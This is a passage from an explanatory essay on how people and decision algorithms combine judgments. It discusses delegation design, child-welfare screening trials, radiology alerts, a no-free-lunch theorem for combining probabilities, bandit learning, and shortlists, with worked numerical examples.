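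Guo and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm with more complementary information makes a better partner. In their experiment, 421 participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. They saw six features of each house, but the experimenters had disguised two as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could hardly interpret them. One model used all six features and the other only the four that people could understand. The experimenters added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two models were about equally accurate.

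The six-feature model reduced people's percentage error by 6.24 points on average, and the four-feature model by 5.96. This small advantage depended on the screen highlighting the features that gave the model information people lacked. With that highlighting, the six-feature model reduced the error by 6.94 points and the four-feature model by 5.31. The published averages imply that the four-feature model did slightly better in the remaining conditions, where people saw either a conventional explanation or none. The experimenters built the complementary information into the task, so a workplace might offer less of it.

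### Choosing an algorithm to delegate to

Combining two judgments requires someone to collect both. A person who delegates a case to an algorithm and doesn't review the result contributes only the choice to delegate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how to design an algorithm for this arrangement.

In one model, the person and the algorithm each observe some features of a case, and neither can distinguish cases that differ only in features it doesn't observe. The person judges which of them makes smaller errors on the kind of case this appears to be. If it is the algorithm, the person delegates the decision, and the algorithm decides using only the features it observes.

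One of the paper's examples is a shopping agent that knows the state of the market, while its user knows what they need and how urgently. The right action is the highest price worth paying. The table below puts the paper's numerical example into these terms. The user can recognise only the row, the agent can recognise only the column, and all 16 combinations are equally likely.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
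|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Most accurate agent's price | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Best delegate's price | 5.33 | 2.67 | 40 | 0 |

An agent designed to be as accurate as possible on its own uses the average of each column. But the user knows that purchase C is worth 40 in any market and will never delegate it. Including C in the averages makes the agent pay too much for everything else. The best delegate leaves C out, which lowers its average squared error on the other purchases.

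| | Working alone | With the user choosing when to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate agent | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best delegate | 267.6 | 5.3 |

The user alone would have an error of 204. By any ordinary test, the best delegate is worse than the "most accurate" agent, because it would offer almost nothing for purchase C in three of the four markets. This does no harm because nobody asks it to buy C. The user's decision to delegate shows that the purchase is not C, which the agent could not observe but the designer can build into it beforehand. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the difference between the two designs has no upper limit. In other examples, the team's error grows indefinitely with the most accurate agent but stays constant with the best delegate.

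To find the best delegate, the designer must decide which kinds of case the delegate should handle. With 20 kinds, there are more than a million possible selections. The agent's price in a given market is an average over all the kinds it handles, so removing one kind changes how well it serves the others, and the designer can't consider each kind separately. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a manageable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

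The problem is much easier when the right price is the sum of one amount that depends only on what the user knows and another that depends only on what the agent knows, with the two kinds of features varying independently. The designer can then sort the purchases by the user's amount and consider only sets of purchases that are next to each other in the list. The problem is also manageable when either side has only a few features that the other lacks.

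A company is more likely to release an agent, see what people use it for, and retrain it on those uses. Retraining improves the team's performance until the design stops changing, but it can end at a design that isn't the best one. In one of the paper's examples, retraining leads to an agent that answers 0.3 in one situation and 0.85 in another, when the best delegate would answer 0.9 and 0.1. In simulations with simple linear problems, retraining came close to the best result as the number of features grew. Aiming for as much use as possible, as a company might for commercial reasons, would be worse, because a team can perform far worse with an agent that people use for everything than with the best delegate.

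These results assume that people know whether they or the algorithm will make smaller errors on each kind of case. The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave the algorithm too little weight, so they might well have kept cases that they should have delegated. People also differ in which cases they keep. In an example from Alur and colleagues, one physician ignores an algorithm for patients with high blood pressure, and another ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. The best algorithm for one physician may not be the best for the other. The researchers show that a single algorithm can serve both nearly as well as possible if physicians follow simple rules based on recorded facts when they ignore it, but not if they ignore it for arbitrary reasons.

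### Wrong scores at the hotline

An error at the Allegheny hotline created an unplanned test of whether screeners could use their own information to counter the algorithm's. During the tool's first months, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen displayed scores that were too high or too low, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for the period up to December 2017 and compared them with what the screeners did.

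Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 percent of those with an underestimated score to investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these decisions, since more than half of the investigated reports with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others in this range. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, screeners were about equally likely to send the report to investigation regardless of the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

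They were less successful at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated reports clearly less often only when the displayed scores were among the highest. When the screen wrongly displayed a mandatory label, they sent 57 percent of the reports to investigation, compared with 66 percent of all reports with that label. Dismissing such a report required a supervisor's approval, which may explain some of the difference between how they handled scores that were too high and scores that were too low.

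The study shows that people with their own view of a case can limit the damage from faulty inputs, but it doesn't show that private information from the calls enabled the screeners to do so. Screeners could still open the correct records, and they had learned to read them before the county introduced the tool. A call about a family with a troubled record may also be more alarming, so a screener could make the right decision without noticing anything wrong with the score.

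### A trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Better Together?* because they randomly decided which cases came with a score. Their trial ran for 17 months in a large Colorado county and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For roughly half of the households, the team could look up a score much like the Allegheny hotline's. For the others, the same screen showed no score. Households kept their assignment if someone reported them again.

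The score summarised the family's history but not the current allegation, partly because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that calculated the scores. The workers knew which inputs the tool used and could look up nearly all of them. They also heard the full allegation, which the tool lacked.

The researchers measured harm with an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries and exposure to drugs. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions involving injuries fell by 21 percent, though this result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). The numbers of further reports and removals to foster care did not change detectably.

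The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and high-scoring children no more often, but their choices improved. Children whose cases they dismissed later came to less harm than dismissed children in the control group, although this difference too was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries more often, in about 11 percent of the children they visited compared with 6 percent.

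The teams' notes suggest an explanation. Teams that had the score mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to consider the family's history. The trial also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which would have been illegal. The researchers therefore had to calculate, rather than test, how the algorithm would have done alone, and they estimate that the teams with the score did better.

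### Advisers and their students

People can also use private information to choose how to help someone, and that choice is harder to evaluate than a prediction. In a trial at Georgia State University, 520 students received intensive advising supported by an algorithm that flagged academic risk, and 517 received standard advising. After four years, the first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 5,269 meetings to find out whether the advisers had contributed something the algorithm could not.

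One adviser learned that a student's medical condition made walking long distances impossible, and arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. The student went on to achieve high grades. The researchers call an action like this "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's outcome.
- The adviser chose it because of something the algorithm's data did not contain.
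- It helps this student more than it would help a student to whom that fact did not apply.

The researchers adapted the indistinguishability test to look for such actions. Among students with the same recorded features, they checked whether an adviser's action was related to later grades or to whether the student stayed enrolled. Five kinds of action passed, and from this they estimate that two out of three actions were plausibly expertly targeted. The advisers' written comments, which often mention family circumstances, money problems or career plans, support this.

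Schechtman and colleagues prove that recorded features, actions and outcomes cannot establish expert targeting without further assumptions. Suppose that students who receive a certain kind of advice later do better. The advice may have helped them, or the advisers may have given it mainly to students who were already more motivated. Conversely, if advisers concentrate on students with family emergencies, effective help can appear harmful because those students still do worse than others. The randomised trial doesn't resolve this, because it tested the whole programme and did not vary what the advisers knew. Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions where the programme had significant benefits.

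### How much information the two sides should share

These studies complicate the earlier finding that overlapping information can make an algorithm's advice harmful. At the Allegheny hotline, access to the records the algorithm used helped screeners make good decisions when its scores were wrong. In Colorado, workers could look up almost everything the tool used and still made better decisions with the tool.

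The overlap depends on what people have taken into account, which may be much less than they could look up. A radiologist has already studied the X-ray by the time the algorithm's prediction arrives, but a social worker with a few minutes for a case may never have put together the family's history, so a summary of it would be largely new to them.

Shared access is most valuable when inputs are likely to be wrong, or when a person has to recognise when an algorithm can't be trusted. Someone who delegates without reviewing the result especially needs it, because they will have no later chance to notice a mistake. Separate information is more valuable when the algorithm's inputs are reliable and the person has little time, since rereading the same records adds less than finding out something new. It is also useful when a formula will combine the person's judgment with the algorithm's, because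 separate sources are less likely to repeat the same error.

An institution can compromise by letting the person consult the records without requiring a full review in every case. The Colorado teams worked much like this. They heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score and could open the family's records if the score seemed wrong.

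## What can be done when only answers are exchanged

Often there are no records to check, and only two numbers are available. For example, a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 60 percent, an algorithm puts it at 40 percent, and the hospital must decide whether to treat the patient. A fixed rule for such cases would be convenient, such as averaging the two numbers, following the more confident side, or treating only when both are above 50 percent.

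Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study rules that turn two probabilities, one reported by each side, into a yes or a no, and always give the same answer to the same pair. They assume that each side's probability is calibrated and that each side, deciding alone, would answer "yes" above 50 percent and "no" below. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate side, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity, which requires beating the better side. They prove that a reliable rule must still always follow the same side, except where the other side is completely certain, so any other rule can be less accurate than either side alone.

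### Two hospitals with identical reports

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each report either 60 or 40 percent, and the four possible pairs of reports are equally common. The table shows what share of patients have the disease at two imaginary hospitals.

| Doctor reports | Algorithm reports | Have the disease, hospital A | Have the disease, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 90% |
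| 60% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 50% |

All reports at both hospitals are calibrated. At hospital A, for instance, the doctor reports 60 percent for patients in the top two rows, whose disease rates of 40 and 80 percent average 60. Each side is right 60 percent of the time when it decides alone. The hospitals differ only in what happens when someone combines the reports.

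| Rule | Correct at hospital A | Correct at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor (or always the algorithm) | 60% | 60% |
| "Yes" only if both report 60% | 45% | 70% |
| "Yes" if at least one reports 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Best possible rule for that hospital | 80% | 70% |

The cautious rule in the second row does well at hospital B, but at hospital A it is worse than tossing a coin. The more liberal rule does well at hospital A but badly at hospital B. At hospital A, the disease is rarer when both sides suspect it than when only one does, which may look odd. This could happen if old scars look suspicious to both, while each recognises some genuine signs that the other misses.

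Calibration measures how often each side's own reports come true. To choose a rule, a hospital needs to know how common the disease is for each *pair* of reports, which it can't work out from two separate track records.

### Why every other rule can fail

The proof starts from the fact that a rule which doesn't always follow the doctor must overrule the doctor on some pair of reports. It then constructs a group of patients for whom this is a mistake. The cautious rule, for example, overrules the doctor when the doctor reports 60 percent and the algorithm 40. Imagine 19 patients:

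| Patients | Condition | Doctor reports | Algorithm reports | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ill | 60% | 40% | No |
| 4 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | No |
| 9 | Healthy | 0% | 40% | No |

The doctor can't tell the six ill patients from the four healthy ones in the next row, and correctly reports that 60 percent of these ten are ill. The algorithm can't tell the ill patients from the nine healthy ones in the last row, and correctly reports 40 percent for these fifteen. The doctor classifies 15 of the 19 patients correctly, while the algorithm and the rule each classify 13 correctly.

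In another group of 19 patients, the roles are swapped, so the algorithm is right for 15 and the doctor and the rule are each right for 13. Over all 38 patients, the rule is right for 26, fewer than the 28 that the doctor and the algorithm each get right. For any rule that overrules the doctor on one pair of reports and the algorithm on another, the same construction gives a set of patients on which the rule does worse than both.

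When a calibrated doctor and a calibrated algorithm disagree, following the more confident side is guaranteed to be right only if that side is certain. Suppose the algorithm reports a 95 percent chance of illness for each of 100 patients, five of whom turn out to be healthy, and the doctor reports 40 percent for exactly those five. The doctor is still calibrated if they also report 40 percent for five patients outside this group, four of whom are ill. Following the more confident side would then be wrong every time the two disagree about the 100 patients. If the algorithm had reported 100 percent and was calibrated, all 100 patients would be ill.

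Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one side decide and having the other correct only obvious errors. A call screener who sees that the tool has scored the wrong family could safely overrule it. But people can feel certain and be wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds if some of their corrections are mistakes.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions in which every mistake counts equally. If the hospital needs only a probability and measures squared error, averaging the two reports never does worse than the worse side. In the example, averaging reduces the error from 0.24 to 0.235 at both hospitals. The difficulty returns when someone has to act on the average. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Tossing a coin to choose whom to follow is safe in the limited sense that its expected accuracy can't fall below the worse side's, but it can't exceed the better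 side's either.

### Knowledge that gets around the theorem

Independent judgments help, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for juries in 1785. If three jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 64.8 percent of the time. Two such jurors gain nothing from voting, because there is no majority when they disagree. A doctor and an algorithm could still gain from independence if their reports varied in strength, but they often look at the same evidence, which makes their mistakes less independent and also causes double counting.

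A record of past cases is more practical, but it must contain both reports and the outcome for each case. In a record of 100 patients, both sides would have reported 60 percent for about 25. About 10 of those 25 would have had the disease at hospital A, compared with 22 or 23 at hospital B, so even this short record would usually be enough to tell which rule to use. Alur and colleagues' method for finding cases that algorithms can't tell apart needs such a record, as do algorithms that learn when to defer to a person.

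A hospital could also use the record to change the algorithm's reports. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that even a combined prediction that makes the best use of the two reports may not stay calibrated with respect to everything the person knows. One remedy is multicalibration, which makes a model's probabilities correct within many groups of cases instead of only on average. If those groups reflect the doctor's reports, the algorithm at hospital A would report 40, 80, 80 and 0 percent for the four rows of the table. These numbers would already include the information in the doctor's reports, so the hospital would not need a rule for combining the two.

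Partial knowledge of how the two sides' errors are related is sometimes enough. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), a decision-maker doesn't know the exact relationship but knows that the errors are negatively correlated, meaning that when one side's estimate is too high, the other's tends to be too low. The paper constructs a rule that overrules the person only where this would help under every possibility the decision-maker hasn't ruled out. Negative correlation is a strong condition, though, when both sides rely on much of the same evidence.

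Knowing only how often the two sides are wrong about the same patient is less useful, because that figure is 15 percent at both imaginary hospitals, and they need different rules. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the two sides' mistakes is below a threshold. Their formula is exact only when both sides are barely better than chance. For two sides that are each 80 percent accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Shared mistakes do limit what a team can gain, but a hospital can't use the formula to predict whether its own team will succeed.

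Where each side is strong matters more. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, two kinds of case are equally common, and the average loss is 0.75 for the person and 0.5 for the algorithm. Someone combining their answers gives the algorithm three quarters of the weight on the first kind of case and one quarter on the second.

| | Person's loss on the two kinds | Algorithm's loss on the two kinds | Average loss of the combination |
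|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Different strengths | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.45 |

The averages and weights are the same in both rows, but the combination beats the algorithm only when the two sides have clearly different strengths. Even then, not everyone benefits, because on the second kind of case the combination has a loss of 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the person alone.

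### Learning while deciding

A record of past cases goes out of date when a hospital replaces its algorithm or its doctors start responding to it differently. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) ask how quickly a person and an algorithm can learn to work together as they go along. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it.

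In each round of the model:

1. The algorithm sees its own facts about the case, which the person doesn't see.
2. It sends the person a recommendation. This can be an action, a score, a highlighted image or anything else that summarises its facts.
3. The person sees the recommendation and some private facts of their own.
4. The person chooses one of K actions.
5. Both sides learn which action the person chose and how well it turned out, as a reward between 0 and 1.

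The algorithm has N₁ possible rules for turning its facts into a recommendation. The person has N₂ possible rules for turning the recommendation and their private facts into an action. Both have the same objective, the highest total reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. The difficulty is finding two rules that work well together.

The model measures their success by regret, which is the reward they lose over T rounds because they didn't know the best pair of rules from the start:

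regret = T × (average reward of the best pair) − (total reward they obtained)

Both terms are expected values. A regret of 10,000 over a million decisions means an average loss of 0.01 per decision.

In a hypothetical case, the algorithm reports "high risk", the doctor treats the patient and the patient recovers. A different rule would have reported "medium risk". To judge that rule by this patient's recovery, the algorithm would need to know whether the doctor would still have treated the patient. It can't work this out without knowing both the doctor's private facts and how the doctor uses them. The doctor has a similar problem, because they don't know which other recommendations the algorithm might have sent.

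A single decision-maker with all the facts and all the rules does not have this problem. They can see which action every pair of rules would have chosen, so each outcome is evidence about many pairs at once. The number of rules therefore appears in the mathematics inside a logarithm, which grows very slowly.

### What the missing information costs

The table gives results for a million decisions with two possible actions and 1,000 rules on each side. An upper bound guarantees that a particular method will do no worse than the bound on any problem of this kind. A lower bound means that every method does at least this badly on some problem.

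| Situation | Bound on regret | T = 1,000,000, K = 2, N₁ = N₂ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No private information and no opacity | At most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)) | About 7,400 |
| Private information or opacity | At least c√(TN₁) | About 31,600 × c |
| Both, with the person choosing the algorithm's rule | At most √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)) | About 235,000 |

The c in the second row is a positive constant whose value the theorem does not specify. The two upper bounds amount to average losses of 0.0074 and 0.235 per decision. The person and the algorithm would need a thousand times as many cases to bring the second bound down to the first. At 80 decisions a day, the Allegheny hotline would need about 34 years to make even a million.

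Bordt and von Luxburg prove the lower bound by showing that the problem includes the one a gambler faces when looking for the best of many slot machines. Suppose that each of the algorithm's 1,000 rules always sends its own message. Each day, the doctor has a private list of messages that call for treatment, and treats the patient only if the algorithm's message is on it. Treatment always succeeds in this example, so the reward depends only on whether the day's message was on the list. Because the algorithm never sees the list, it has to try the messages one after another to find out which is on it most often.

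In another version of the proof, both sides have the same facts, but the algorithm can't see how the doctor turns them into a list. Either private information or opacity is therefore enough to make learning slow. Removing one, for instance by giving the algorithm all the doctor's data, may not help if the other remains.

This doctor is rather artificial, since a real one would notice that treatment always works and would start ignoring the messages. The theorem rules this out by assuming the doctor sticks to a fixed rule. The researchers also describe a version in which the right action changes unpredictably from case to case, so that ignoring the messages wouldn't help. They are convinced the result still holds there, but they only outline the argument.

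### Letting the person choose the algorithm's rule

The third row of the table comes from a method in which the person tells the algorithm which rule to use. The person keeps a weight for every pair made up of one of the algorithm's rules and one of their own, based on how well the pair has done so far. In each round, they choose a rule for the algorithm at random, with higher-weighted rules more likely to be chosen. They receive the algorithm's recommendation, then choose an action from their own rules in the same way. After seeing the reward, they update the weights of all pairs that include the algorithm's chosen rule.

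The person can compare all 1,000 of their own rules after every case, because they know what each would have done with the recommendation. They learn nothing about the algorithm's other 999 rules, whose recommendations they never saw. In the formula, N₂ appears only inside the logarithm, while N₁ also appears outside it. Trying each of the million pairs of rules separately would be far worse, because the guarantee would be larger than the greatest regret possible in a million rounds.

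Developers already do something similar when they train a few candidate models on old data and test which works best with doctors. With five candidates instead of 1,000, the guaranteed limit on regret falls from about 235,000 to 13,000. But regret now measures the distance from the best of the five, which may be a poor model, so the result depends on how good the developers' ideas are about what will help a doctor. At the extreme, a hospital that introduces a single risk score has nothing to compare it with.

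### When the two sides can learn separately

Learning is much faster if neither side's best choice depends on what the other does. Bordt and von Luxburg call this policy space independence. Let Y(g, f) be the average reward when the person uses rule g and the algorithm uses rule f. The condition is that, for any two rules on each side,

Y(g₁, f₁) − Y(g₁, f₂) = Y(g₂, f₁) − Y(g₂, f₂)

Changing the algorithm's rule must have the same effect on the average reward whichever rule the person uses. Hospital alerts can easily violate this condition. For example, a more sensitive alarm might raise the average reward from 0.75 to 0.85 with a doctor who examines each flagged patient before treating them, but lower it from 0.80 to 0.60 with a doctor who treats every flagged patient immediately. Which alarm is better then depends on which doctor responds to it.

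When the condition holds, each side can learn as if the other were simply part of its surroundings. Their regret is then at most

√(8T max{K, |R|} ln(max{N₁, N₂}))

where |R| is the number of different recommendations the algorithm can send. With two recommendations and the same numbers as before, this is about 10,500, not far above the 7,400 for a single well-informed decision-maker.

One way to meet the condition is to assign each case to either the person or the algorithm, using a procedure that stays fixed while both sides learn. Neither side's rule then affects the other's cases. Another way is to keep one side's behaviour fixed. Research on algorithms that learn to defer usually does this by assuming that the person's accuracy doesn't change.

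The algorithm must also have only a small number of possible recommendations. The doctor with the private list never changed their behaviour, but the algorithm still learned slowly because it had 1,000 messages to choose from. A detailed picture can tell a doctor more about a case than a yes or no, but the more kinds of message an algorithm can send, the longer it may take to learn which ones help.

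If the algorithm is held fixed instead, the person's task is manageable. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) examines a person who learns when to act based on two confidence values, their own and the algorithm's. If each value has ten levels, there are 100 pairs and 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign a yes or no to each pair. Nobody could try all of these, but the single-learner formula uses the natural logarithm of that number, which is only 69, so the regret over a million decisions would be at most about 16,700.

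Many institutions use none of these arrangements. Their algorithm suggests yes or no, the staff gradually learn when to overrule it, and the developers keep improving it. Bordt and von Luxburg suspect, but have not proved, that learning is slow here too, even though there are only two possible recommendations.

All these results assume perfect learners with unlimited memory and computing power. Real doctors would generally do worse on the hardest problems, though most real problems may be easier than the ones in the proofs. Doctors also can't try out a rule on patients just to see what happens, so much of the experimenting has to happen in controlled studies before an algorithm goes into use. But "the person" in the model can stand for a whole profession, whose members learn from one another as well as from their own cases.

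### Five years of scans for lung clots

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) study how radiologists actually respond to an algorithm over several years. They collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists at one US hospital system had read between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Eight sites introduced the algorithm between August 2019 and July 2022, and it gave an answer for 53,880 of the scans.

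The algorithm outputs a yes or a no. A "yes" moves the scan to the top of the queue and triggers an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area, while a "no" produces only a grey marker. In either case, the radiologist can see the whole scan and makes the diagnosis.

On average, radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the algorithm's positive answers and 97 percent of its negative ones. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept a "no" more readily than a "yes". But the gap is weak evidence about radiologists' trust in the algorithm, because clots are uncommon and this alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a clot, and the algorithm detects 90 percent of the clots and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other patients. A radiologist who ignored the algorithm and was always right would agree with 83 percent of its positive answers and 99 percent of its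 negative ones.

They rejected nearly 30 percent of the positive answers in the first year. This fell to 12 or 13 percent by the second year and then stayed roughly level. They overruled only 2 to 3 percent of the negative answers throughout.

This pattern would appear if the radiologists had learned from later results that most of the flags were correct, but also if they had become less critical and begun to defer to the algorithm out of habit, which researchers call automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement because they fear liability for missed clots. The software's interface also improved during these years, and more sites joined.

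Individual radiologists seemed to differ widely. Five years after the introduction, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the positive answers, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the algorithm flagged about one in ten. A typical radiologist would therefore see only about seven flags a year, and rejecting two or three would be enough to make someone look unusually sceptical.

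Follow-up scans give limited evidence of who was right, because very few patients had one within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot but the algorithm had not, both the radiologist and the algorithm found no clot on 54 percent of the later scans. When a radiologist had rejected the algorithm's positive answer, both found no clot on 65 percent of the later scans and both found one on 31 percent. These percentages are consistent with groups of just 48 and 26 patients. A negative second scan also doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have dissolved the clot.

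Comparing the years before and after the algorithm's introduction also doesn't settle whether it helped. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot hardly changed, from 10.11 to 10.25 percent. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true of deaths within a year, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34 to 5.13 percent of patients, an increase more than five times its standard error. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56 to 75 percent, so the increase in deaths isn't evidence that the algorithm harmed anyone. For the same reasons, it would be wrong to credit the algorithm with any improvement.

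The study can't show a causal effect because it has no record of what the same radiologist would have diagnosed on the same scan without the algorithm. When a radiologist agreed with an alert, the alert may have changed their mind, or they may have already seen the clot. For the typical radiologist, more than 99 percent of alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. The researchers plan to estimate the causal effect from the different starting dates at the eight sites and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

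For the same reason, these 53,880 scans don't provide the paired reports a hospital would need to get around the no-free-lunch theorem. Each pair must include the radiologist's own answer, but the diagnosis on file may already reflect the algorithm's. A hospital could collect the missing answers by asking radiologists for a provisional diagnosis on a sample of scans before the alert appears.

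## When an algorithm flags more cases than people can review

The radiologists in the lung-clot study read every scan, whether or not the algorithm had flagged it. Many institutions, though, use an algorithm because they can't look at every case. Their staff see only the cases it flags, and if there are more of these than they have time to read, accurate flags may go unread.

Suppose that an algorithm screens 100,000 cases, of which 1 percent are real infections, attacks or whatever else the institution is looking for. It flags 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the others:

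1,000 × 0.90 + 99,000 × 0.05 = 900 + 4,950 = 5,850 flags

Only 15 percent of these flags mark real cases, although the algorithm classifies 95 percent of all cases correctly. Harmless cases are so common that a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than there are real cases. A team that can review 4,000 flags leaves 1,850 unread. If the team reviews flags in the order they arrive, it will leave about 285 real cases unread, nearly three times the 100 that the algorithm missed.

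### The cost of clearing the backlog

The institution could raise the threshold for a flag, read the highest scores first, or hire more reviewers. The table compares these options on the assumption that the scores of real cases and of other cases form two bell curves of equal width, and that reviewers recognise every real case they read.

| Arrangement | Flags reviewed | Real cases found | Reviews per real case |
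|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold, in order of arrival | 4,000 | 615 | 6.5 |
| Threshold raised until there are 4,000 flags | 4,000 | 858 | 4.7 |
| Current threshold, highest scores first | 4,000 | 858 | 4.7 |
| Current threshold, enough staff for every flag | 5,850 | 900 | 6.5 |

A higher threshold and a ranking give the same result here because both select the 4,000 highest scores. The results differ when the workload changes, because someone has to set a threshold in advance, and in a week with 20 percent more cases it will produce 4,800 flags. With a ranking, reviewers stop when they run out of time. But the algorithm must then pass on its scores, since flags alone don't show which cases to review first.

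Either way, 42 real cases that the algorithm had flagged at the old threshold go unread, and they are not a random selection. If the algorithm gives one group of patients scores that are too low, reviewers will rarely see that group's cases and may never discover the problem.

Reading every flag would take 46 percent more staff. The added staff would find 285 more real cases (one per 6.5 extra reviews) if the team had been reading flags in order of arrival, but only 42 more (one per 44) if it had already been reading the highest scores first. It therefore makes sense to sort the flags by score before hiring anyone.

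Raising the threshold further until half of the flags were real would make the algorithm miss 32 percent of the real cases.

### Choosing from a shortlist

An algorithm can also narrow the options within a single decision. A doctor choosing among many diagnostic labels might see only the few that the algorithm ranks as most likely. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses this arrangement. The algorithm ranks n items and shows the person its top k, and the person picks one. With k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with k = n the person does. For any k in between, the person can't choose an item that the algorithm has left out.

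The Mallows model describes imperfect rankings by making an order less likely the more inversions it contains. An inversion is a pair of items in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three items, B the second best and C the worst, and each inversion halves the probability of an order.

| Order | Inversions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 |
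| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 |

A comes first in 12 of the 21 parts, so a person or an algorithm with this accuracy finds the best item 57.1 percent of the time when working alone.

Now let the algorithm show its top two items to a person who is equally accurate and ranks the items independently. The shortlist contains A and B with probability 12/21, and A and C with probability 6/21. In the remaining 3/21 it lacks A, and the best item is lost. The person ranks A above B with probability 14/21 and A above C with probability 16/21. The chance of picking A is therefore

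12/21 × 14/21 + 6/21 × 16/21 = 264/441, or 59.9 percent.

In 20.0 percent of cases, the person picks A after the algorithm ranked it second, and in 17.2 percent, the person rejects A after the algorithm ranked it first. The difference is the gain of 2.7 points. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and independent, a shortlist of two always produces some gain in this model, however many items there are.

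The pair does better when the person is the more accurate side, because the person has to recognise the best item on the list, while the algorithm only has to keep it there. Suppose that one side alone finds the best of the three items 57.1 percent of the time and the other 51.8 percent. If the person is more accurate, the pair succeeds 57.7 percent of the time, which is better than the person alone. If the algorithm is more accurate, the pair succeeds 56.3 percent of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone.

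Anchoring can also easily erase this gain. People who see the algorithm's order before forming their own may shift theirs towards it. The model represents this with a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the person's ranking varies around the correct order, and at 1 it varies around whatever order the algorithm produced. In the three-item example, a weight of 0.25 lowers the pair's success rate to 57.0 percent, which is enough to eliminate the gain. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 53.8 percent, and a weight of 1 lowers it to 47.6 percent.

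A fully anchored person does worse than the algorithm because they add errors without adding knowledge. They take the algorithm's first choice two thirds of the time and its second choice otherwise, for reasons unrelated to which is better. This result holds for every shortlist and every level of accuracy, but it depends on how anchoring is defined in the model, since a person who always took the first item on the list would match the algorithm.

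An institution could reduce anchoring by showing the shortlist in random or alphabetical order, so that the person sees which items the algorithm selected but not how it ranked them. The person's ranking and the algorithm's would still not be independent if both relied on the same evidence. The analysis consists of proofs and simulations, which leaves open how strongly real doctors would anchor on such a list.

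### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

The calculation with 5,850 flags assumed that reviewers read the last flag as carefully as the first. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings as they become more numerous or repetitive. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians have too little time to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians gradually stop noticing a particular alert as they get used to it.

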